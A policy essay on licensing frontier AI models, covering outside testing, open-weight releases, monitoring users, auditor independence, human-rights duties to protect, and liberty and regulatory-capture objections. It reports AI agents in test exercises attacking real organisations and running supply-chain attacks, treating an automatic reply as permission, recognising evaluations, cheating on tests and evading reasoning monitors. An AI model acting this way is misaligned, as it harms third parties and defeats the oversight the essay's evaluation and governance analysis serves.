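Requiring outside tests does not remove the danger, because outside testers can also lose control of the models they test. AISI ran one cyber exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had allowed internet access and disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, but had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour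 of discovering it. A private testing company reported its own incident at about the same time, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the US Senate in September for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". That is practical for ordinary internal use, such as letting a model write the company's software. It cannot work for the first dangerous test, because an authority cannot require a test's results before allowing it to run.

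At that stage, the licence conditions have to apply to the laboratory. A licence could require real isolation from the internet, live monitoring by someone with the power to stop the run, and insurance that covers testing. The same rules should bind government institutes and private testers. They would apply from the first time a model above a set capability level runs with tools, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

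### Open-weight releases

Licence conditions cannot control what happens to downloaded copies of a model, whose new owners can retrain it and remove its refusals. Before an open-weight release, testers therefore need to examine the model as a hostile owner could modify it, with the safeguards removed and some extra training.

Removing dangerous material before training may withstand fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights, better than teaching a finished model to refuse, but this is not guaranteed. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

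Some conditions on the original developer still apply after the release. The developer can keep paying into a compensation fund, warn the public about newly discovered dangers and publish fixes, although nobody has to install them. A fund is especially useful because victims may never find out who ran the copy that harmed them.

Open-weight models also limit what conditions on closed models can achieve. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, withholding a cyber capability from customers of closed models gives defenders around half a year to prepare, unless the authority can also hold back open models. That time still helps organisations that use it to repair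 their systems.

### Protecting users by monitoring them

A company can notice that a user is planning suicide or an attack only if a person or a program reads the conversation. This reduces the user's privacy, in some cases to protect someone else rather than the user.

Florida's demands show this tension. Uthmeier has complained that OpenAI hides children's conversations from their parents, according to NE Herald's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman, claims ChatGPT put children at risk*. Showing parents those conversations could save a suicidal child, but it could endanger one who has asked about violence at home. Florida also wants OpenAI to exclude minors and to collect less data from young children without notice, but it can hardly exclude minors without collecting some information about their age.

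A licence can reduce this conflict by limiting the purpose of monitoring. Software could check only for serious dangers on a published list, and a trained person could review each alarm before the company contacted a parent or the police. The company could delete everything else quickly and use none of it for advertising. An inspector would need some records to check that the company complies, so the rules should specify in advance which records the company keeps and for how long.

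Even careful monitoring will drive some people, including some of those it was meant to catch, to open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody watches. That weakens the case for very intrusive monitoring, which would take away ordinary users' privacy while the most determined attackers went elsewhere. This objection applies less to monitoring meant to protect children and people in distress, who mostly use whatever app is already on their phone.

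### Can an authority trust the test results?

Conditions about records, insurance and isolation are fairly easy to inspect, but those about what a model will do depend on tests. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that such tests require a lot of judgement.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used a simulated security exercise to test whether the model would attack software outside the exercise. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automatic reply to use its best judgement as approval. Complete attacks still happened occasionally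 after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope.

The cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour, were off throughout. The 29.2% also comes from one kind of scenario, and customers mostly ask for other things, so it does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. The simulation harmed no real system, but the result is a warning about what could happen if the filters failed or if someone ran the model without them, as OpenAI did in its July tests.

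OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* seems to contradict this, reporting that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one dangerous situation. An authority that saw only the company's average would miss the worse behaviour, so a licence should require separate results for each serious danger.

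AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. The model may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and changed its behaviour. The results could then be too reassuring if a model is more careful when it detects an examiner, or too alarming if it takes more risks because it concludes that nothing is real.

Other evidence suggests the worry is justified. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models records from both tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The models of 2026 are much more capable. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who its human operator was, despite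 AISI's first attempts to prevent this.

Models also break the rules of tests. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cyber exercises and found that all of them cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An evaluator who reads only the final score could credit a model with a skill it never used, and would miss the rule-breaking.

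Examiners can learn more from a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reports in its overview that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitoring of that reasoning when testers told them to. OpenAI has not shown that they do so without being told to. Still, clean reasoning records are weaker evidence for these models than for earlier ones.

Testing is still useful. In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in the company's own safety tests, according to a legal bulletin on Mondaq. This result is easy to believe because a company gains nothing by inventing a failure that stops its own product launch. A pass deserves more suspicion because it lets the company start selling. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by mid-November on its own judgement that the newer model was good enough, whereas a licence would have required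 it to convince someone outside the company.

### Who should do the checking

The developer knows most about its model and has the strongest reason to pass it. Most licensing proposals therefore call for an outside evaluator, but they differ on whether that should be a government body or a private firm that the developer pays.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government do this work first, because no independent private industry for it exists yet. Approved private firms could take over gradually as the industry grew, while the government kept the final authority to act if they failed. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private organisations from the start.

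Private firms can pay higher salaries, hire faster and add staff when several developers want evaluations at once. A government institute with a few dozen specialists could become a bottleneck. Officials can also misuse the power to license. The Common Dreams article, which strongly supports licensing, warns that an administration might use a licence to extract favours such as military access to models.

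Government teams have already shown that they can do the technical work of evaluation. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had released it. The team first thought attackers could not use the flaws, then built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI took part voluntarily, but a licence would give an evaluator access that the company could not withdraw after a bad result.

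The main weakness of private evaluation is that developers pay the firms that evaluate their models. A firm that fails too many models may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Aviation has a related problem, because the FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a committee of the House of Representatives investigated and criticised the conflicts of interest this created.

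An authority can make auditors' pay depend less on what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

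This is good evidence for collecting fees from developers and letting the authority choose the evaluator, and it gives more hope for private evaluation than the aviation case does. Measurements would be harder to repeat on an AI model than on a chimney, because the model may act differently from one run to the next and the developer may have updated it in the meantime. To repeat a sample of tests, the authority would need the developer to keep the exact version that the evaluator examined, and the evaluator to keep complete records of every run.

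## The state's legal duty to protect people from private actors

A government that could license frontier AI might decide not to. Whether it is free to make that choice depends on the country. European human rights law and the German constitution impose a duty to protect, which means that a state must take reasonable steps against serious harm done by private companies and individuals. Human rights lawyers call this a positive obligation. The US Constitution generally contains no such duty. (The Responsibility to Protect, despite its name, is a separate political commitment about genocide and other mass atrocities.)

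Where the duty exists, courts decide whether a state has breached it by asking what the authorities knew, what they could have done, and whether they took reasonable care. A state can therefore meet its duty even when a company hurts someone.

### What the European court has required

In the leading case, *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the police had violated the right to life. A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and the police suspected the teacher of attacks on the Osman family's property. In March 1988 the teacher shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

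The court held that a state breaches this duty if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person or persons, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have averted it. The court added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The Osmans lost on the first condition, because the judges could find no moment at which the police should have realised that the teacher was about to kill.

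Most dangerous industries threaten whoever is nearby, as in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). In April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried the slum houses below it. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger in a report almost two years earlier, but the authorities took no effective action. Turkish courts later fined two mayors about ten euros each and suspended the fines.

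The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities in ways suited to the particular risk. The public must be able to get information about the danger, and officials must investigate properly when people die. The duty did not depend on whether the authorities could have identified the victims in advance. Public bodies ran the rubbish tip, but the court said that the duty applies to any activity, public or not, that may endanger life.

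A later judgment, *Vilnes v Norway* (2013), which involved private companies directly, shows that a state can run a licensing system and still breach its duty. Divers working for the North Sea oil industry had suffered lasting injuries. The companies used different decompression tables, which set how fast a diver may come up, and treated them as business secrets. Norway had licensed and inspected the industry, but it lost the case because it had not ensured that the divers received essential information about the risk.

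*KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) extended the duty to harm that builds up slowly from many sources. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. By 16 votes to 1, the court found a violation of the right to private and family life, which it read as including protection from serious effects of climate change on health and well-being. Switzerland had missed an earlier emissions target and had never quantified how much it could still emit.

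Two parts of the court's reasoning matter beyond climate change. The women had to show only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better Swiss policy would have prevented it. The court also gave states little freedom over whether to aim for adequate protection, but a lot over how to achieve it. The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented, arguing that his colleagues had gone beyond what the convention allowed them to decide. The majority stressed how unusual climate change is, so lawyers cannot assume that the same reasoning covers AI.

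### The Kalkar decision

In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court connected licensing with the state's duty to protect. A farmer near Kalkar had challenged the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it consumed. The administrative court in his case doubted that the Atomic Energy Act gave officials a clear enough basis for licensing such a reactor, and asked the constitutional court whether the act was valid.

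The court upheld the act. It held that Parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision would greatly affect citizens' lives and freedoms, and that Parliament had done so. Parliament could leave the technical detail to officials. But if later developments undermined the basis of its decision, the constitution could oblige Parliament to reconsider it.

The act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage that were necessary according to the "state of science and technology". The court compared this with two weaker standards in German law:

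| Standard | What the authority has to ask |
|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Does the plant follow what most practitioners already accept? |
| State of technology | Does it use the most advanced methods that engineers have developed? |
| State of science and technology | Does it have every precaution that the latest science considers necessary? |

Under the third standard, the authority must refuse a licence if a precaution is scientifically necessary but nobody can yet build it. Because the standard refers to current knowledge, its requirements also become stricter over time without a new statute. The court welcomed this because it keeps the protection of fundamental rights up to date. It thought a fixed list of technical rules might have protected people less well.

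The duty to protect came from the constitutional rights to life and physical integrity. A state does not usually have to act against every remote danger, but the court held that even a remote probability of a nuclear accident triggered the duty because of the kind and severity of harm it could do.

Yet the court refused to demand absolute safety, because that would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every state licence for technology. It relied instead on what it called practical reason. A licence was lawful only if, by the best available science, damage to life, health and property appeared practically impossible. The court held that all citizens had to bear the remaining uncertainty as members of society. This is the residual risk for which the decision is famous, and the court put no number on it.

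The authority would have to refuse a licence for even the best available reactor if it still had a realistic chance of a disaster. The residual risk that citizens have to accept is therefore narrower than whatever danger remains after a company has done its best.

Germany's Kalkar standard also differs from cost-benefit analysis. In the invented licensing example earlier, immediate release was the best choice under cost-benefit analysis, even with a 1% chance of disaster. Under the Kalkar standard, an authority would refuse the release however large the benefits, because it could not call a disaster with a 1% chance practically impossible.

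With frontier AI, as with nuclear reactors, scientists may be unable to tell whether a danger exists. Germany's Federal Administrative Court addressed this problem in 1985, in a case about a planned reactor at Wyhl. It held that necessary precautions also cover possible harm that current science can neither confirm nor exclude. The same rule for AI would prevent a developer from treating a possible danger as residual risk because tests were inconclusive, but it might also block every new frontier model for years. Parliament would have to decide whether to apply the nuclear standard to AI, since the constitutional court was reviewing a standard that legislators had already chosen.

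The Kalkar reactor was finished in the mid-1980s but never went into operation, and the site is now an amusement park.

### No general duty in the United States

Joshua DeShaney was four years old in 1984 when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Over the previous two years, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received reports of abuse and recorded suspicious injuries, but they left him with his father. Under the *Osman* test, he would have had a strong case because officials knew who was in danger and from whom.

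The Constitution forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that this limits what the state may do to people but does not oblige it to protect them from one another. The main exception covers people whom the state has locked up or otherwise taken into its care. Some lower courts recognise another exception where officials created the danger or made it worse, but it would be hard to extend this to a regulator who merely approved a faulty model.

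Justice William Brennan's dissent in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* argued that because Wisconsin had set up an agency to deal with child abuse, neighbours and doctors passed on their suspicions and assumed that somebody would act. Hospitals and companies might similarly relax their own precautions if they believed that a government institute had checked an AI model. The majority rejected Brennan's view, however, and people in the United States who rely on such checks have no general constitutional claim if the checks fail.

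The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets it as requiring states to protect people from private actors. But when the United States ratified it, it declared that the main provisions would not by themselves be enforceable in American courts.

*DeShaney* leaves Congress and the state legislatures free to license AI, but a victim generally cannot use the Constitution to make them do so. This limit matters because most of the leading developers are American.

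### The company's own responsibility

A state's duty to protect people is separate from what a developer must do where the law sets no requirements. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the state meets its duty. Both must help provide remedies for victims.

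For companies, the central task is human rights due diligence. A company should identify how its activities could harm people, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and report on them. This applies to anyone the company affects, so third parties count as much as customers. Before the July 2026 tests, due diligence by OpenAI would have meant asking who could be hurt if the agents got out, and asking again after the warnings in May and June.

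The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a developer solely for breaching them. They also let governments choose their methods. The official commentary recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures.

UN bodies have begun to apply this framework to AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers governments that buy or use AI and businesses that do not develop it themselves, but not frontier developers. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a broader 2026 report by the UN human rights office examines states' duties from the design of an AI system through to its sale and operation.

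### What a state would have to know about a model

The *Osman* test would rarely help a victim of a frontier model. In July 2026 even OpenAI's responders missed what the warnings meant, and a government relying on the company could hardly have known more. No one could have named Hugging Face as the likely target in June. The test fits narrower cases, such as when a developer tells the police that a particular user is planning to kill a particular person.

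In *Öneryıldız*, by contrast, the knowledge that counted was an expert warning to the authorities about a dangerous activity. The British government now has several such warnings. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed of AI progress brings "huge risks", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on those risks. AISI's results from the simulated Zero Energy network followed a day or so later.

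After this, Britain could not easily claim to have been unaware of the danger. But the Istanbul experts had described one mechanism at one site with people living below it, while Burnham's main warning was about future systems that might improve themselves with little human involvement. A judge might find that warning too general to establish which precaution the government should have taken, and by when.

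A government also cannot avoid the duty by remaining ignorant, because the test includes what it ought to have known. The British position looks weak on this point. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18, points out that developers work with AISI voluntarily. This arrangement does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. Like the Norwegian diving companies, developers have commercial reasons to keep some of this information secret. If the duty to protect requires anything specific for frontier AI, a legal power to obtain the information is the most obvious candidate.

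### Why the duty does not by itself require a licence

*Öneryıldız* comes closest to requiring a licensing scheme, because the court included licensing in its list of what regulations for dangerous activities must cover. A lawyer could reasonably argue that frontier models are dangerous in the same way as chemical plants, so the full list applies to them, but this probably relies too heavily on one sentence. In later cases, including *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), about deadly mudslides, the court left the choice of means largely to the state and asked whether the chosen measures worked.

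The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, follows the same approach. It covers AI use by both public authorities and private actors, as Stoyanova explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. For private actors, a state may apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks by other suitable means. Council of Europe guidance also lets states develop their own risk assessment methods, as long as these meet the treaty's baseline. Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it.

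A state could therefore try to meet its duty without requiring licences. It could compel developers to hand over test results and report incidents, set binding rules for dangerous internal tests, give an authority the power to stop a model, and punish companies that ignored that authority. These measures might well amount to reasonable care for a model that stays on the developer's servers, provided the authority had the staff and information to act in time.

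Open-weight models are harder to control after release because nobody can recall them. A state that knew such a model was dangerous would struggle to show that its measures could have worked. It would need some control before release, such as a licence or a waiting period during which the authority could object.

The duty also covers only measures within the state's powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most frontier models come from companies based in the United States and China. Britain can regulate what these companies offer to people in Britain, but it cannot send inspectors into a Californian laboratory without American cooperation. Whether the United States or China owes Britain anything is a separate question about duties between states.

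### Who could sue

A victim usually cannot sue an AI developer under human rights law. Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 applies only to public authorities, and private companies do nearly all AI development, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes in its summary of Parliament's findings. The victim would have to sue the company under tort or consumer law, or sue the government for failing to protect them.

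The second route has a large gap because the act lets people challenge a public authority's failure to act but expressly excludes a failure to propose legislation to Parliament. British courts therefore could not use the act to hold the government liable for not proposing an AI bill. A victim could still complain that the police ignored a specific warning, or, after trying the British courts, complain about the lack of a law to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

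The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only people who are directly affected. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown high enough exposure and an urgent enough need for protection. It allowed their association to sue, but its reasons were specific to climate change. A campaign group worried about future AI models might therefore not be allowed to sue, while the family of someone already killed would have a much clearer case.

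The European Convention protects the property of companies, so a company in Hugging Face's position could rely on that right, though not on the right to life. Öneryıldız also won his property claim, for the loss of his house. A state has more latitude when only property is at stake, so a claim over having to rebuild a few servers would be weak.

Licensing would make suing easier, as the Kalkar case shows. The farmer could challenge the reactor's permit before the reactor was fuelled, and he did not have to prove that Germany lacked an adequate nuclear policy. If an authority licensed a frontier model, people at particular risk might ask a court to check whether the authority had applied its own conditions. When the developer alone decides, they have no official decision to challenge.

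### The Joint Committee's case for an AI bill

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, concluded that British law does not protect people adequately. Its inquiry began in July 2025 and drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) starts from three features of AI systems: nobody can fully see why they produce their results, people often don't know that an organisation is using them, and mistakes can spread very widely and quickly.

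Existing law mostly applies when an organisation puts a system to use. Powerful developers can pass liability on to their customers, who are often less able to find or fix problems. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block a dangerous one, according to the committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee concluded that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which would often be the developer.

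It made 20 recommendations, by the count of Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. One would require due diligence from everyone in the supply chain, in proportion to their role and the danger, and so turn much of the companies' responsibility under the UN principles into law. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists several others that would affect frontier developers:

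- a ban on developing very powerful systems that might evade effective human control
- prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights
- compulsory submission of powerful new models to AISI for testing
- a new regulator able to forbid a launch or order a system off the market

The second of these is a licence and the last includes a stop power. It is less clear that every frontier model would need approval, because the same model can be used to summarise a novel or to help decide whom an employer dismisses. The committee's main examples are sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work and face recognition in public places. These are good reasons to control particular uses, but licensing the release of a general-purpose model has to be justified more by dangers such as the July break-in, which the committee also considered.

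Some of those who would apply the law or be subject to it were less convinced. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". This is a serious objection on privacy, but it does not address the risk of an AI agent hacking systems. Lawyers at Brabners doubted that one regulator could understand every sector, and worried about driving developers abroad (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*).

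In March, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain already meets its human rights obligations (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). In 2024, the government had promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but its 2026 programme contained no AI bill, according to the charity Glitch's *AI*. The government's reply to the committee was due by November 14, but on November 17 Ludlam and colleagues were still advising businesses to look out for it.

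*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) reports that ministers proposed a narrower measure in October, a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the clause could give the state some of the information it lacks. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for more, including a power to halt deployment and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Burnham was asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they could still decline.

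## The claim to deploy without interference

When an authority refuses a licence, the developer can object that it has a right to publish and sell its own work, and its customers can object that officials are keeping a useful tool from them. Both are claims to non-interference, the freedom to act without obstruction by others. Everyone, including people who will never use the model, can also object to officials holding this much power without rules that bind them. This is a claim to non-domination, which people can make even when officials have blocked nothing.

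### What the harm principle protects

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. A state that follows this principle can demand protection for third parties before a release, because Mill accepted that the state may act before harm occurs. He also warned that governments abuse preventive powers more easily than the power to punish.

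Mill's harm principle gives a developer's claim to sell its model less protection than a customer's claim to obtain it. Mill regarded trade as a social act because it affects other people, and he defended free trade mainly because it worked better than official control. When he discussed limits on the sale of poisons, he objected on behalf of buyers, not sellers.

Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, because honest buyers would pay more and sometimes be unable to get it. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded who bought the poison and why. A licence could likewise require warnings, and identity checks for customers who want help with hacking. But Mill was thinking of crimes by the buyer. A register of OpenAI's customers would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack, because no customer ordered it.

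Conditions that protect adult users from themselves are harder to defend on Mill's terms. He excluded children from his harm principle, and a company that deceives its users cannot claim that they consented. But if an adult understands the risks of a chatbot and still wants to talk to it all night, Mill would say the state should not interfere.

Mill protected the publication of opinions much more strongly than he protected trade. Releasing a model's weights resembles publishing because it gives researchers something to study, but unlike publishing an opinion, it also gives strangers a working system.

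### Power that nobody has used yet

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can lack freedom even if nobody interferes with them. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but he could give one at any time, and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this power to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices "domination".

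On his account, interference is not arbitrary when the people it affects have effective control over it. A law can give them that control if it binds the officials who apply it, courts hear complaints, and voters can change it. Such a law may stop someone from doing what they want without dominating them.

Companies can dominate people too. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff decided whether to continue a dangerous test, and Hugging Face had no say even though the decision put its servers at risk. If the government gave up all its powers over developers, third parties would depend entirely on the developers' goodwill. Non-domination is therefore an argument for public control of developers as well as officials.

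Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree with Pettit. They think a power to interfere makes people less free only to the extent that someone will probably use it. If they are right, an official who almost never blocks a model leaves developers freer than a strict statute does. Pettit replies that a count of actual interference leaves out the work people must do to keep the goodwill they depend on, such as flattering the powerful and avoiding anything that might annoy them.

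### Licensing as a restraint on speech

Until 1695, English printers needed official approval to print a book. Under the First Amendment, American courts are very suspicious of such prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release one looks like the old printing law.

The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s the US government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel held that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The decision is not a binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then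 relaxed its rules. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

Programmers read source code to learn what the developer thinks, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights for that purpose. Weights therefore have a weaker claim to protection than code. A research paper about the model has a stronger claim than either, and a licence would have little reason to cover it.

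The legal status of a model's output is unsettled. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, issued an early ruling in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, brought by a mother whose son had killed himself. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which is close to the users' claim that Mill took most seriously. Her ruling does not bind other courts.

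If a court did apply the full rules on prior restraint, a licence would lose its main feature, which is that the applicant normally carries the burden of proof. In *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to carry that burden, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The Court was less strict in *Thomas v Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for large events in parks. Because those permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say, the city needed only clear standards and a way to challenge its decisions in court.

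A licence that tested whether a model can break into computers would have a fair chance of falling under the more lenient rule. One that tested the political views in its output, as China's filing system does, would almost certainly fail. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, worries that officials would use vague powers over AI to punish a company whose model they considered "too woke". This is a good reason to ban political conditions in the statute, but not a reason to avoid testing for hacking ability. Officials could still invent a technical reason for a political refusal, and a court would need to see their evidence to tell whether they had.

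### The cost of delay to users

Licensing delays good models as well as bad ones. After Congress tightened American drug approval in 1962, the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that patients had lost more than they had gained. Later researchers traced part of the fall to other causes, because new drugs also became less frequent in countries without the new rules, but they still found that regulation had an effect.

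Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious. If they approve a product that turns out to be disastrous, everyone will know whom to blame, but if they delay a useful one, hardly anyone can identify the people it would have helped. With AI, those people include the staff who defend hospitals and banks against hackers and could use the model to find weaknesses before the hackers do.

An authority can reduce the losses from delay by giving defenders access before the general public. It can also work to a deadline, with a duty to explain any extension. Neither measure eliminates the losses. Mill thought that once an activity endangers others, society should weigh the advantages of restricting it against the disadvantages. He would not have let the benefits of deployment settle the question alone, because third parties bear a risk they never accepted.

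### Large companies and regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the rules that govern them and shape those rules for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Critics had an obvious reason to suspect it in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the government license models above a certain level of capability.

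*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns that licensing can protect established companies from competition. One reason is that the cost of an application is fixed. A hypothetical $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Established companies also employ most of the experts who would advise the authority on its standards.

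A high threshold answers the point about cost fairly well, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford a review, and smaller developers would not need a licence. But Guha and colleagues also warn that the scope of AI regulation tends to grow, so a statute should make it hard for officials to lower the threshold on their own. Smith, who supports licensing, accepts that overly broad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

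The point about expertise is harder to answer, but it also applies to the alternatives. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes the companies' existing voluntary commitments and their testing partnership with the government as building blocks for federal rules. A framework built on arrangements that the largest developers helped shape would suit those developers, whether or not it included a licence. Disclosing the authority's meetings with companies, and limiting how soon officials can go to work for them, would help a little.

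### Developers of open-weight models

A statute that required every licensed developer to monitor how people use its model and cut off dangerous customers would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, because their developers can do neither.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands concentrate power and create single points of failure. If a few models run everywhere, one weakness can affect everyone at once. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and repair faults in software. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports them on one point, because its investigators needed an open-weight model when the hosted ones refused their requests.

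A fairer test would measure how much danger a release adds to what attackers can already do with other available models. An open-weight model that is no better at hacking than those already on the internet adds very little, so an authority should approve it quickly. If an open-weight model would give anonymous attackers a new ability, refusing its release would interfere heavily with the developer and its users, but approving it would leave third parties no later chance of protection.

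The objection is strongest when the best open-weight models come from abroad. An American licence would then restrict American developers while people in the United States kept downloading Chinese models. The developer would carry the whole burden, and third parties would gain at most some extra time.

### Doubts that licensing works

In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the cost of training a model of a given capability keeps falling, so more people will be able to build one, and stopping them would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of computers. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they added that testing a model often cannot show whether it is safe. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster.

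Falling costs mean that a licence cannot keep a capability scarce forever, but a delay may still be worthwhile, particularly if defenders use the time. The email example fits misuse well but the July break-in less well, because no human user in the break-in had a bad purpose. Still, the agents were dangerous partly because OpenAI had switched off the filters and left a route to the internet open. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the surroundings matter, but that is also a reason to set licence conditions for the laboratory.

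Guha and colleagues raise the more practical problem that there is no agreed way to measure qualities such as safety, and that the government lacks people who could do it. Smith agrees about the shortage of staff, and thinks speed may be an AI regulator's most important quality. A slow authority with weak tests could impose all the burdens of a licence and provide very little protection. The events of 2026 suggest what happens when a government intervenes before it has that expertise.

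### What the US government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The administration had opposed most AI regulation until then, but it moved quickly towards testing. By early May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

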